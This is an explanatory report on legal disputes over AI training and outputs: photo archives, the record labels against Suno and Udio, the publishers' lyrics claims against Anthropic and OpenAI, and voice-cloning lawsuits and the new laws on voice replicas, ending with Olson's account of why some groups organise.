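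Britain has no copyright register, but Getty still had trouble proving what it owned. It failed to prove that it owned two photographs of storm clouds over the Gabba cricket ground in Brisbane, because the photographer's only surviving contract was with a different Getty company. Smith also found that seven of the licences she examined were not exclusive, which matters because normally only an owner or an exclusive licensee can sue. Getty wanted her to find that Stability had used millions of its works, but she thought checking the rights in each one was plainly impractical.

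Proving a case like this is expensive. *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* (Hersey, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Getty and Stability had each spent over £7 million on the English case, and that the court regarded Stability as the overall winner so far. In a statement quoted by BusinessCloud, Getty said that "even well-resourced companies" struggle to protect their work when developers don't have to disclose their training data. The Andersen plaintiffs could never have paid that much themselves, and depend on a law firm that is willing to wait for payment.

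Photo companies with large, well-documented archives still sue in the United States. Evox Productions, a car photography company, has sued Stability, Runway and DeviantArt over at least 100,000 pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. By suing in California, it may avoid the problem that ended Getty's training claim in London. The studios did not face that problem because Midjourney is a Californian company.

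An independent artist who owns her characters could use the studios' argument. Andersen's comics have a recurring main character, and if a generator reproduced that character, she could sue over the output without claiming ownership of a style. But many illustrators draw characters that belong to their clients. If a model reproduced the Disney characters Mengert drew, the claim would belong to Disney, and she probably has no claim over a model that only imitates the way she draws.

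## Why did some record companies trade their lawsuits for licences?

Universal, Sony and Warner, the three largest record companies, sued the music generators Suno and Udio in June 2024. Warner has since settled with both and licensed its music to them. Universal settled with Udio but is still suing Suno, and Sony is still suing both. The usual explanation for the licences is that a few companies own most of the valuable music, so a developer can get permission in a handful of negotiations. That helps explain why deals were possible, but not why three similar companies chose differently.

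### The song and the recording

Otis Redding wrote "Respect", and Aretha Franklin recorded her own version in 1967. A music publisher usually controls the copyright in a composition like Redding's, which covers the melody and words, and a record company usually controls the copyright in a recording like Franklin's. A film-maker who wants Franklin's version on a soundtrack needs permission from both.

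Imitating a recording is legally much easier than copying part of it. Once a song has been released in the United States, anyone may record a new version by paying the composition's owner a royalty at a rate set by law. The owner of the earlier recording gets nothing, even if the new version sounds exactly like the old one. But a producer who copies even two seconds of the earlier recording may be infringing.

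This rule leaves record companies with a weak claim over most of what a music generator produces. If a generator imitated the sound of Franklin's record with a new tune and new words, neither the recording copyright nor the song copyright would help much. If it reused Redding's melody, the publisher could sue but the record company couldn't. Record companies' best claim is over the copies of their recordings that the developer made for training.

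In UMG Recordings' *Complaint* (2024), the labels said they were not alleging that Suno's outputs infringed their recordings, unless evidence showed that the outputs contained parts of the originals. Music publishers own a song's words as well as its tune, and words are easy to recognise in a chatbot's answer, so their main cases against Anthropic are about lyrics.

### The labels' evidence

Suno would not say what it had trained on, so the labels looked for evidence in its outputs. They prompted it with descriptions of famous records and the original lyrics. A prompt describing 1950s rock and roll with an "energetic male vocalist" helped produce 29 tracks resembling Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode". The labels printed the scores side by side to show where the notes matched. Another prompt, which included "buble" and "sway", produced a close match to the opening of Michael Bublé's "Sway".

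Supplying the lyrics makes a match more likely, as researchers found when they got the song generator YuE to replicate songs. The complaint also describes the successful attempts without giving the number that failed. Both points would matter more if the labels were claiming that ordinary users often get copies, but even an occasional close match suggests that the song was in the training data.

The most persuasive examples involved producer tags, short sounds that producers add to their tracks as a signature. One Suno track opened with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt hadn't mentioned him. Similarly, the Getty watermark appeared in Stable Diffusion's pictures.

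The labels no longer need to rely on such clues. In its September 2026 answer, Suno (2026) admitted that it had built its model from tens of millions of recordings and had taken audio from YouTube with YT-DLP, a free downloading program. It denies that this was unlawful.

### Who settled, and on what terms

| Label | Suno | Udio |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Still suing, with a second suit filed in September 2026 | Settled and licensed, October 2025 |
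| Sony | Still suing, with a second suit filed in September 2026 | Still suing, with a second suit filed in July 2026 |
| Warner | Settled and licensed, November 2025 | Settled and licensed, November 2025 |

The companies have published only outlines of these deals, and none has disclosed the price. Universal Music Group (2025) announced that Udio would keep its existing product in a "walled garden", with filters and software to identify copyrighted songs, until Udio's new service with Universal opened. Udio soon stopped users from downloading their songs, then gave them 48 hours to save old ones after many complained.

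Universal's artists who opted in would earn money both when Udio trained on their work and when users made something from it, according to Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026*. Songs would stay on the service. In July 2026 Udio adopted copy protection for its streams, according to Advanced Television's *Udio chooses BuyDRM to protect AI music platform* (2026).

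Warner's agreement with Udio, like Universal's, covers both recordings and compositions, according to Bloomberg's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Warner's agreement with Suno required Suno to replace its existing models with licensed ones. Suno did so on 9 September 2026 with a set of models called v6, which it developed with Warner, the music company BMG and the distributor Believe.

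Jack Brody, Suno's chief product officer, said the company had trained v6 from scratch without data from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Suno used licensed music and records of users' preferences between two versions of a song. But Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026) noted that Suno hadn't said which catalogues it used or how much music they contained.

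Universal's choice of Udio over Suno may have depended on downloads. A song that stays inside Udio can't compete with Universal's artists on Spotify. Suno capped subscribers' monthly downloads but did not end them, and Believe can distribute some Suno songs to streaming services. Warner seems to have accepted that, while Universal has not. This is an inference from the published terms, and a disagreement over price could also explain Universal's choice.

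The labels' settlements came four or five months after Judges Alsup and Chhabria had called AI training transformative, and soon after Anthropic's settlement with authors. The labels could see that they might lose on fair use, and the music generator companies could see what losing might cost. Settling also gave the labels a say in how the service would work, which a judge was unlikely to order.

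Universal Music Group has also licensed a company it wasn't suing. In September 2026 it announced a deal with ElevenLabs, an AI audio company, for a service on which fans can remix songs by participating artists (Universal Music Group, 2026). Angelo (2026), in *UMG and voice AI giant ElevenLabs launch AI-powered music platform*, described such licences as a way to turn AI music companies from targets of lawsuits into paying customers.

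### What Universal and Sony are still claiming

The main question in the first Suno case is whether the training was fair use. In August 2026 Judge F. Dennis Saylor let the labels add a claim about how Suno got the music. The claim falls under Section 1201 of the same 1998 act that the programmers used against GitHub. That section forbids bypassing a technical lock that controls access to copyrighted work. YouTube uses a "rolling cipher" to hide the address of the file behind each video, and the labels say Suno bypassed it.

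Suno replied that the cipher controls copying, not access, because anyone can watch YouTube. Saylor thought the labels' claim plausible but wanted evidence of how the tools worked, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026). The labels had first asked to add the claim in September 2025, weeks after Anthropic's settlement. As in *Bartz*, a developer might win on training and still owe money for how it collected the works.

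On the same day, Saylor refused to let the labels add 61,026 recordings to the 560 already in the case, because adding them would delay a ruling on fair use. Universal and Sony then filed a separate suit over 60,202 recordings that they had identified after getting access to Suno's training data, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026).

The extra recordings raise the maximum statutory damages for copyright infringement from $84 million, for 560 recordings, to about $9 billion, for 60,202. That is well above the $5.4 billion at which investors valued Suno in June 2026. Suno says that any infringement was innocent. If the court agreed, it could award as little as $200 a recording, or about $12 million for the second suit.

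Suno also accuses the labels of copyright misuse, a defence that can stop owners from enforcing their copyrights while they are using those copyrights to extend a monopoly unlawfully. The labels wrote in their first complaint that together they control "a great majority" of the world's most commercially valuable recordings. That statement helps show how much Suno copied, but it also helps Suno argue that the labels have too much power.

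Sony Music and UMG allege that Suno's new models still infringe their copyright because the company found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*).

A ruling is still some way off. The parties' main motions in the first suit are due on 22 June 2027, and Suno has asked Saylor to pause the second suit until he decides fair use in the first, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). That decision could also test market dilution, the theory that the writers who sued in *Kadrey* failed to support with evidence. The labels cite a report by the streaming service Deezer that AI-made tracks made up more than half of its daily uploads in July 2026. They would still have to show that people play these tracks instead of theirs, because upload counts don't measure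 listening.

Similarly, a judge refused to let Sony expand its first suit against Udio, so Sony filed another over thousands of recordings, according to Law360's *Sony Lobs Another Copyright Suit Against AI Music Generator*.

### Three owners or 100,000

An invented example illustrates the effect of concentrated ownership. Suppose a licence to a large body of music is worth $50 million to a developer, which offers the music's owners $30 million in total. Negotiating with a large company costs the developer $1 million. Finding one musician, checking what that person owns and agreeing terms costs $400.

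| Who owns the music | Paid to owners | Cost of bargaining | Result for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies | $30 million | $3 million | Gains $17 million |
| 100,000 musicians, each bargaining alone | $30 million | $40 million | Loses $20 million |
| 100,000 musicians with one agent | $30 million | $7 million | Gains $13 million |

The third row assumes that the agent's negotiation costs $5 million and that paying each musician costs $20. In the second row, there would be no deal even if every musician were willing to accept the average payment of $300, because reaching each one costs more than that.

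The real licences partly fit this pattern. The first came from the largest owners, which also have publishing arms, so one negotiation could cover both kinds of copyright. Even such a negotiation doesn't clear every song, because several writers with different publishers may share one composition.

But concentrated ownership doesn't guarantee a licence. Sony's holdings are as concentrated as Warner's, yet Sony has signed with neither generator. The film studios suing Midjourney also own large catalogues and have not settled. A company large enough to license its music cheaply can also afford years of litigation, and it could win larger damages because it owns so much.

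Suno also did not need permission from all three majors. It released v6 with music from Warner and smaller partners, so Universal and Sony could not stop the product by withholding their recordings. Concentrated ownership therefore makes a licence affordable, but whether the two sides agree on one also depends on price, control over the service and how each side rates its chances in court.

### Napster, sampling and streaming

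Record companies had faced similar choices with Napster, which launched in 1999 and let people copy songs from one another's computers for free. The five major labels of the time sued within months. In October 2000 Bertelsmann, the German owner of one of them, lent Napster money to build a licensed service. The other labels kept suing, an appeals court sided with them in 2001, and Napster went bankrupt before the licensed service could replace the free one. Universal, Warner and a group of publishers later won settlements worth about $300 million from Bertelsmann for having kept Napster running.

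Winning in court didn't bring customers back. The labels opened two subscription services of their own, but at first neither offered the other's music. Apple's iTunes Store, which opened in 2003 with songs from all five majors, was much more popular. Even so, US revenue from recorded music roughly halved between 1999 and 2014. Growth returned when services such as Spotify sold access to nearly all music. The majors licensed their music to Spotify and took shares in it.

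That history gives record companies a reason to license new technology early, and in their complaint against Suno the labels cited their streaming deals as proof that they do. The comparison is imperfect, because Napster gave away the labels' own recordings, while Suno sells new tracks that may compete with them. An incomplete catalogue also matters less for a generator, since a user who asks for a sad country song may not care whose music it was trained on.

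Sampling means reusing a piece of an existing recording. In 1991 a federal judge stopped the rapper Biz Markie from selling a song that sampled Gilbert O'Sullivan, and in 2005 an appeals court told musicians, "Get a license or do not sample." Another appeals court disagreed in 2016 over a very short horn sample in Madonna's "Vogue", but by then paying for samples was normal. A producer generally needs two licences, one for the recording and one for the composition, which made albums built from dozens of samples very expensive.

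Some producers avoid paying the record company by hiring musicians to replay the part, which the sound-alike rule allows. A music generator does something similar on a huge scale, but training it involves downloading millions of recordings, whereas a session player can usually learn the part by ear.

### Song lyrics in Claude's answers

Music publishers have an advantage because they own the lyrics. In October 2023 Universal's publishing arm, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over lyrics that Claude could reproduce. Sites that display lyrics normally pay for a licence, so the publishers could point to an existing market that a chatbot might replace. Anthropic agreed to keep filters that block answers reproducing lyrics, but in March 2025 Judge Eumi Lee refused to stop the company from training on lyrics while the case continued.

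In March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs in both training and outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic replied that training was fair use and that users, not the company, caused any outputs containing lyrics, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

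The two sides then argued about whether Anthropic needed the lyrics. Anthropic said it had no particular need for them. Copying is easier to excuse when the copier had a reason to use that particular work, so the publishers treated this as an admission that defeats fair use. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) describes their filing. Anthropic answered that a general-purpose model needs essentially all the text on the public web, and that it had collected lyrics only as a by-product, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). That argument would justify copying almost anything, which may be why the publishers prefer to talk about what Claude does with lyrics.

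Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 and did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026), which cited Reuters. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that she seemed open to the idea that AI-generated "mash-up" lyrics could be fair use. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. The categories matter because a complete lyric, a new verse in a songwriter's style and a mixture of several songs raise different questions under copyright law, and she could reach a different answer for each.

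### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court had already ruled for the songwriters in a similar dispute. GEMA, which collects royalties for German composers, lyricists and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". ChatGPT had reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on most points. It held that the models contained the lyrics, because short prompts could make the models reproduce them, and that storing them this way was copying. European law allows copying for text and data mining, which means analysing large collections of works for patterns. The court held that this exception covers preparing training data but not a model's lasting retention of whole lyrics. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, since the users had asked only simple questions.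 The ruling was open to appeal.

The Munich decision conflicts less with the English ruling against Getty than it seems to, because Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion stored no copies of its pictures, whereas GEMA could show a model reproducing particular lyrics nearly intact. Its reasoning would help songwriters much less if a model had not memorised their lyrics.

GEMA also sued Suno, in a separate case about songs, and won in the same court on 31 July 2026. *Humans 1, AI 0* (Green, 2026) called the ruling a landmark. Suno disagrees with the ruling and in September was considering an appeal, according to *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell* (Schwarzkopp, 2026). Danish and Canadian collecting societies have also sued Suno.

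GEMA, which represents about 100,000 members, is a real example of the single agent described above. In 2024 it proposed a standard licence under which AI companies would pay 30 per cent of their net income from generated music. A society can keep the cost of arranging licences low even when many people own the rights, but it can't make a developer accept the price, and GEMA went to court after publishing its offer.

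### Musicians outside the deals

Independent musicians who own their recordings have no major label to negotiate for them. The country singer Tony Justice brought a proposed class action against Suno on their behalf in June 2025, arguing that the majors' lawsuits left them without a remedy. Justice's *First Amended Complaint* (2025) accuses Suno of copying music from online platforms to make tracks that imitate real artists and compete with them. A group including the composer Magnus Fiennes filed a similar proposed class action in Illinois in October 2025 (Woulard, Attack the Sound and colleagues, *Complaint*, 2025).

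Unlike the majors, Justice also claimed that Suno's outputs infringed his recordings, which Suno (2025) called the main difference between the two cases. The sound-alike rule makes that claim difficult unless an output contains actual sounds from a recording. His stream-ripping claim looks more useful. Saylor let it continue in August 2026, and it allows damages of up to $2,500 for each act, generally without requiring him to have registered the music first. The programmers had found section 1202 attractive for the same reason.

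Not all independent companies are seeking licences. Round Hill Music, which is suing Suno and the data-scraping company Bright Data, says its damages could reach $1 billion and that it doesn't intend to settle. The singer Jason Isbell's class action concerns musicians' names and identities, including their voices, which a label's copyright licence may not cover.

Independent artists who release music through the distributor Believe can now choose to take part in Suno's new services, an arrangement that works much like a collecting society. But Constantin reported that labels would receive money as soon as v6 launched, while artists had to wait for a product that didn't exist yet. Being signed to a major label doesn't guarantee artists a share either, and the American musicians' union has sued Warner and Universal over the settlement money.

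## Why did voice cloning lead to new laws?

Copyright doesn't protect a voice, so singers and actors imitated by AI systems had much weaker legal grounds to sue than authors or record companies. American states already had laws about the commercial use of a person's identity, and they could extend those laws without waiting for Congress. Performers, unions and record companies asked them to. Phone scams and a fake call imitating a president then made the wider public worry about cloning too.

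### Bette Midler and the Ford commercial

Copyright protects an audiobook's text and recording, but not the narrator's voice. Cloning that voice to read new words copies none of the audiobook's text, and the rule that allows sound-alike recordings also allows the imitation.

Treating a voice as a copyrighted work would be risky, because owners can sell copyrights. A singer who sold the rights to their voice in a bad contract at 20 might need the buyer's permission to sing at 40.

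The right of publicity protects voices in some cases where copyright doesn't. In the mid-1980s Ford's advertising agency wanted Bette Midler to sing "Do You Want to Dance" in a car commercial. When her agent refused, the agency bought the right to use the song, hired one of her former backing singers and told her to imitate Midler's record as closely as possible. Midler sued, and in *Midler v. Ford* (1988) a federal appeals court agreed that copyright didn't protect her voice. California's publicity statute didn't apply either, because it covered a person's actual voice and the agency had used somebody else's. But the judges held that a company may not deliberately imitate a well-known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. A jury awarded her $400,000.

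That rule covers only the deliberate imitation of a well-known voice in advertising. It doesn't protect an unknown narrator, a person whose voice a company matches without meaning to, or a teenager whose voice a criminal clones to demand a ransom from her parents.

### Lehrman v. Lovo

Two voice actors who weren't famous have since done better under an older law. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (2025), Judge J. Paul Oetken summarizes what the actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, allege. They say an anonymous customer on the freelancing site Fiverr paid Lehrman $1,200 for recordings and promised to use them only for internal academic research. Another paid Sage $400 for what he called test scripts for radio ads. Both customers, they say, worked for Lovo, which sells text-to-speech software.

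In 2023 the two actors heard a podcast narrator who sounded just like Lehrman. The voice was Lovo's "Kyle Snow". Sage then found that Lovo was selling a clone of her voice as "Sally Coleman". They sued Lovo in New York in May 2024, and in July 2025 Oetken decided which of their claims could continue.

| Claim | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York's publicity statute | Survived | It forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent |
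| Breach of contract | Survived | The Fiverr messages limited what Lovo could do with the recordings |
| Consumer protection | Survived | Lovo sold subscribers "full commercial rights" that it may not have had |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Survived | Lovo had used part of it in a presentation to investors |
| Copyright, training | Dismissed, with permission to try again | The complaint never explained what training involves |
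| Copyright, cloned speech | Failed | Imitating a voice doesn't copy a recording |
| Federal trademark law | Failed | The actors had no protectable mark, and Lovo's advertising wasn't false in the way the law requires |
| Fraud | Failed | It mostly repeated the contract claim |
| Unjust enrichment and conversion | Failed | The publicity statute replaces such claims |

Lovo's main argument was that New York had passed a law about digital replicas of dead performers, so the older statute must not cover replicas of the living. Oetken disagreed. New York's highest court had already decided, in Lindsay Lohan's case over a video game, that a computer-generated figure can count as someone's portrait. HHR Art Law's *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc* (2025) notes that Lohan lost because the judges didn't think the character was recognisable as her. Lovo couldn't use that defence at this stage, since it had advertised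 how closely its clones matched the originals.

Lovo also pointed out that the statute has a one-year time limit. Oetken thought that each new clip might start a new one-year period, because a clone keeps producing new speech. He was more cautious about trademark law. People can sell trademark rights in their own identities, and he cited a case in which the Cousteau Society used such rights against Jacques Cousteau's granddaughter.

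*AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a law professor's commentary, called the case a reminder of "the hazards of not contracting properly with people you don't employ". It also suggests that New York didn't strictly need a new statute to deal with clones of living people. Oetken applied a 1903 statute, which legislators passed after a flour company put a young woman's portrait on its posters without asking and she lost in court.

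### Sky, Bella and a podcast host

A legal claim over an imitated voice is harder to win when the company says the voice belongs to someone else. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a talking version of ChatGPT. Many listeners thought one of its voices, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Johansson said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked her to voice ChatGPT and she had refused. Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration.

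OpenAI withdrew Sky but said the voice was another actress speaking naturally. The Washington Post later reported that the company had hired her months before Altman approached Johansson, and that her agent said nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film. Johansson didn't sue, but she called for legislation. Under *Midler* she would have needed to show deliberate imitation, a claim that Altman's post would have supported and the hiring records would have weakened. A law that gave Johansson control over every similar voice would have kept the other actress from working in her natural voice.

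In August 2024 two audiobook narrators, Karissa Vacker and Mark Boyett, sued the voice company ElevenLabs. They said that two of its stock voices, "Bella" and "Adam", were clones of theirs. They relied on state publicity law and the federal ban on bypassing digital locks, which record companies later invoked against Suno. The case settled before a court decided whether the voices were theirs.

David Greene, a former host on the American radio network NPR, has got further with his lawsuit against Google. He says that one of the podcast voices in NotebookLM, a Google tool that turns documents into audio discussions, imitates him. Google says it hired an actor. In October 2026 a California judge rejected Google's argument that Greene had no valid claim (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*). Greene still has to prove that the voice is his.

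Other plaintiffs object to companies using their voices as training data. Book narrators are among those suing Google and Meta, and both companies have asked judges to dismiss the cases, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026) describes similar suits alleging that nine companies used recordings of their users.

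### What the new laws add

In January 2024 thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which Joe Biden seemed to tell them not to vote in the primary. A political consultant had commissioned the fake. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, ruled that a 1991 law against "artificial" voices in unwanted calls covers AI voices too.

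Tennessee followed in March with the Ensuring Likeness, Voice and Image Security (ELVIS) Act, which legislators passed unanimously. The table compares these measures with later ones. Its entries on who may sue and what is exempt under NO FAKES follow the text introduced in 2025, and the Danish exemptions come from a 2025 draft.

| Law or proposal | What it protects | Who may act | Whom it binds | Main exemptions | Status in late 2026 |
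|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling on robocalls | People who receive calls | The person called, states and the FCC | Callers who use AI voices without consent | Emergency calls | In force since February 2024 |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | Anyone's voice, real or simulated, and likeness, including after death | The person, their heirs or a record company with an exclusive contract | Users, distributors and makers of cloning tools | News, criticism, satire and parody | In force since July 2024 |
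| California, contracts | People who sign away the right to replace them with a replica | The person who signed | Whoever hired them | Clauses that describe the uses, or that a lawyer or union negotiated | In force since January 2025 |
| California, the dead | Replicas of dead personalities for 70 years | Heirs and other rights holders | Producers and distributors | News, satire, parody and documentary | In force since January 2025 |
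| New York, the living | A person's voice in advertising or trade | The person | Businesses without written consent | News and matters of public interest | In force; applied to AI clones in 2025 |
| New York, the dead | Replicas of dead performers for 40 years | Heirs | Users of the replica | News, satire and parody | In force since 2021; strengthened in December 2025 |
| Federal NO FAKES bill | Anyone's voice and visual likeness | The person, heirs, licensees and some record companies | Uploaders, platforms and makers of cloning tools | News, documentary, commentary, satire and parody | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 |
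| Danish bill | Anyone's voice and appearance | The person imitated | People who share replicas, and platforms | Parody and satire | Proposed in October 2026, awaiting parliament |

Unlike *Midler*, the ELVIS Act protects people who aren't famous and covers publishing a voice as well as advertising with it. It also applies to companies that supply a tool whose main purpose is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. A general-purpose generator may fall outside that provision because most people use it for other things.

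The California contract law addresses a problem like Lehrman and Sage's, in which an actor accepts a vague clause and later hears a cloned voice doing the work. New York has a similar rule, and performers' unions have negotiated their own clauses on digital replicas.

The FCC ruling, by contrast, protects the voter who answered the phone and gives the imitated person no new right. It also carries less weight than it did in 2024, because the Supreme Court decided in 2025 that trial judges don't have to follow the commission's interpretation of the 1991 law.

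The NO FAKES Act would create the first federal right of its kind. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026 (McDermott, *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage*, 2026). It would require online platforms to remove replicas that the person portrayed hadn't licensed (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The bill still needs to pass the full Senate and the House.

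Denmark's proposal is the broadest because it starts from the position that everyone owns their face and voice. Someone turned a picture of the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video without her consent. B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026) reports that she hopes the law will take effect at the new year. The News International's *Denmark moves to ban AI deepfakes shared without consent* (2026) notes that parliament must approve it first.

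### Elvis Presley's heirs use the law named after him

On 6 November 2026 the companies that hold Elvis Presley's rights sued Suno in California. The lawsuit will be a serious test of the ELVIS Act, the Tennessee law named after him. Tennessee passed the original version in 1984, after years of litigation over whether Presley's heirs could control the use of his name.

Henderson (2026), in *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*, reports that the plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recordings that they say imitate Presley or infringe their copyrights. They want damages, an injunction, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in Suno's datasets. Suno replied that it doesn't allow prompts that name artists or songs, and that it screens the audio and lyrics users upload.

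Costa (2026), in *Elvis Presley Enterprises Sues Suno Over Cloned Voice Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, called the lawsuit one of the first major cases under the act. The voice claim matters because copyright is as weak against sound-alikes for Elvis Presley Enterprises as it is for the record companies, while the ELVIS Act may cover a new song that sounds like Presley himself.

Suno still has some good arguments. It can say its main purpose is to make songs, not to clone singers. It could question how far a Tennessee law reaches when a company in Massachusetts serves users everywhere. It could also argue that federal law, which permits sound-alike recordings, overrides the state's ban. The judges in *Midler* rejected a similar argument about federal law, and Oetken rejected one in *Lovo* because New York's statute protects a person's identity rather than a recording.

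Presley's rights holders sued Anthropic about two weeks before they sued Suno, according to Schwarzkopp (2026) in *Elvis-Verwalter verklagen nun auch Suno*. Few voice actors could afford such a suit.

### Celebrities, patients and frightened parents

A common explanation for these laws is that voice cloning united people who rarely campaign together, because each could point to a particular person who had been harmed. The NO FAKES bill fits this explanation well. The Recording Academy, which runs the Grammy awards, supports it (Siler, 2026, *Senate Judiciary Committee Unanimously Advances NO FAKES Act*). The American Medical Association also supports it, because fraudsters have imitated trusted voices to promote unproven treatments (*Senate panel passes NO FAKES Act; AMA urges Congressional approval*).

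Ripon Advance's *Senate Judiciary Committee passes Blackburn’s bipartisan NO FAKES Act* (2026) quotes Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of the sponsors, promising protection for everyone "from artists and songwriters to students and everyday Americans". A senator would be unlikely to describe training on novels as something everyone needs protection from.

Fraud made the danger of voice cloning easy to understand. In June 2023 Jennifer DeStefano of Arizona told senators that a caller had demanded a ransom while she heard what sounded like her daughter crying, though her daughter was safe. Americans reported losing $2.95 billion to impostor scams of all kinds in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, but that figure doesn't show how many of the scams used a cloned voice.

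Fraud cases helped people argue for the new laws more than they shaped them. Someone who clones a voice to steal money is already committing a crime and won't ask for a licence. A right to license a voice most benefits people who can sell the use of theirs, and the record companies that may sue on their behalf. Nor was fraud essential to passing such laws. New York's legislature passed its law on dead performers in 2020, mainly at the urging of performers, before convincing clones were cheap.

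Voice cloning seems to have led to new laws largely because its victims are identifiable. Image generators upset both illustrators and the people who appear in fake sexual pictures. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act for the people in the pictures, within a year of its introduction, but it passed nothing for the illustrators. A fake has one obvious victim, while the harm from training on a million drawings is spread across thousands of people, each of whom has to explain it.

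Federal law also probably explains much of the gap between voice and the other fields, because it prevents states from creating their own versions of copyright. Tennessee couldn't have given Nashville's songwriters a right to payment when AI companies train on their songs, but it could amend its publicity law to protect Nashville's singers. Campaigners for voice protections could therefore turn to any of fifty state legislatures, while those for books, code and music had to go through Congress. The voice campaign slowed down once it needed Congress too. Senators published the first draft of NO FAKES in October 2023, and more than three years later the coalition still doesn't have its federal law.

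AI companies have also had little reason to resist. YouTube and OpenAI both supported the 2025 version of NO FAKES. A rule against unauthorised replicas requires them to filter and take down some content, but it doesn't stop them from training on recordings, which matters far more to their business.

### Parody, news and free speech

A ban on voice replicas could make it illegal to do with software what an impressionist does on stage. In 2024 Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign advertisement in which a cloned Kamala Harris mocked herself. California responded with a law against deceptive election material, and Kohls sued. A federal judge blocked most of the law that October and ruled in 2025 that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The law concerned elections, not the right of publicity, but the case shows that a court may protect a parody even when the cloned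 voice is convincing.

The drafters of the replica laws reply that they have written exemptions for this. The ELVIS Act and NO FAKES both exempt news reporting, commentary, satire and parody. New York's statute doesn't cover newsworthy uses, an exception Lovo never claimed for its voices. NO FAKES also exempts documentaries and biographical works. Without that exemption, an actor's heirs might have been able to block an unflattering film.

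Those exemptions should work reasonably well in court, but most disputes would never get there, because NO FAKES relies on platforms to remove replicas after a complaint. EFF, the digital-rights group that opposed the programmers in *Doe v. GitHub*, argues that platforms would respond by filtering out lawful speech, and that the bill could endanger software with legitimate uses. Tech Times' *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18* (2026) put a platform's potential liability at up to $750,000 for each work, which would give a moderator who isn't sure whether a clip is satire a reason to delete it.

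The bill would penalise people who knowingly send false complaints and limit the liability of platforms that act in good faith. These measures would discourage a politician from lying about a parody, but they wouldn't help a comedian whose video is removed because of an honest mistake. Several senators raised First Amendment concerns before the committee vote and said they expected to resolve them before the full Senate votes, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

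## What did unions and trade bodies achieve, and who had none?

The performers' unions that campaigned for laws against voice cloning also negotiated rules on it into their contracts. American screenwriters and actors went on strike in 2023 and won terms on AI that no statute gave them. Freelance illustrators and translators had no union that could strike for them, and few programmers had ever joined a union. Publishers and record companies lobbied governments through their trade associations and helped hold off new copyright exceptions in Britain and, for a while, Australia. All of these groups have won much less on AI training than on any other issue.

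### Why some groups organise

The best-known explanation comes from the American economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in large groups often fail to act together even when they all want the same thing. If a trade association persuades a government to drop a plan for a new copyright exception, for example, every copyright owner benefits, including those who never paid the association. Each owner does best by letting the others pay, and if enough of them do this, the campaign never starts.

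Small groups do better because one member may gain more from a campaign than the whole campaign costs, and so be willing to pay for it alone. Suppose a campaign costs $5 million and is worth $100 million to the group. A record company that gets 30 per cent of the benefit gains $30 million, so it would pay the whole bill if it had to. If 100,000 illustrators shared the benefit equally, each would gain $1,000. The campaign would cost them only $50 each, but one person's $50 makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds, so each illustrator is tempted to keep the money.

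Olson argued that large groups can overcome this by compelling people to pay or by offering members something that outsiders don't get. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, uses the second method. An actor who has never thought about AI may join for access to union jobs, and for health insurance if they earn enough. Once a union exists for those reasons, it can take up a new problem with fairly little extra effort.

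Olson's argument predicts that record companies and film studios will defend their interests easily, because there are few of them. Screen actors and writers should also do well, because they were organised long before 2022. News and book publishers are more numerous but have old trade associations. Illustrators, translators and open-source programmers should do worst. The argument also applies to AI companies, since only a few build the largest generators. Copyhype reported in November 2026 that Meta and TikTok had joined Google in opposing Indonesia's planned changes to copyright law.

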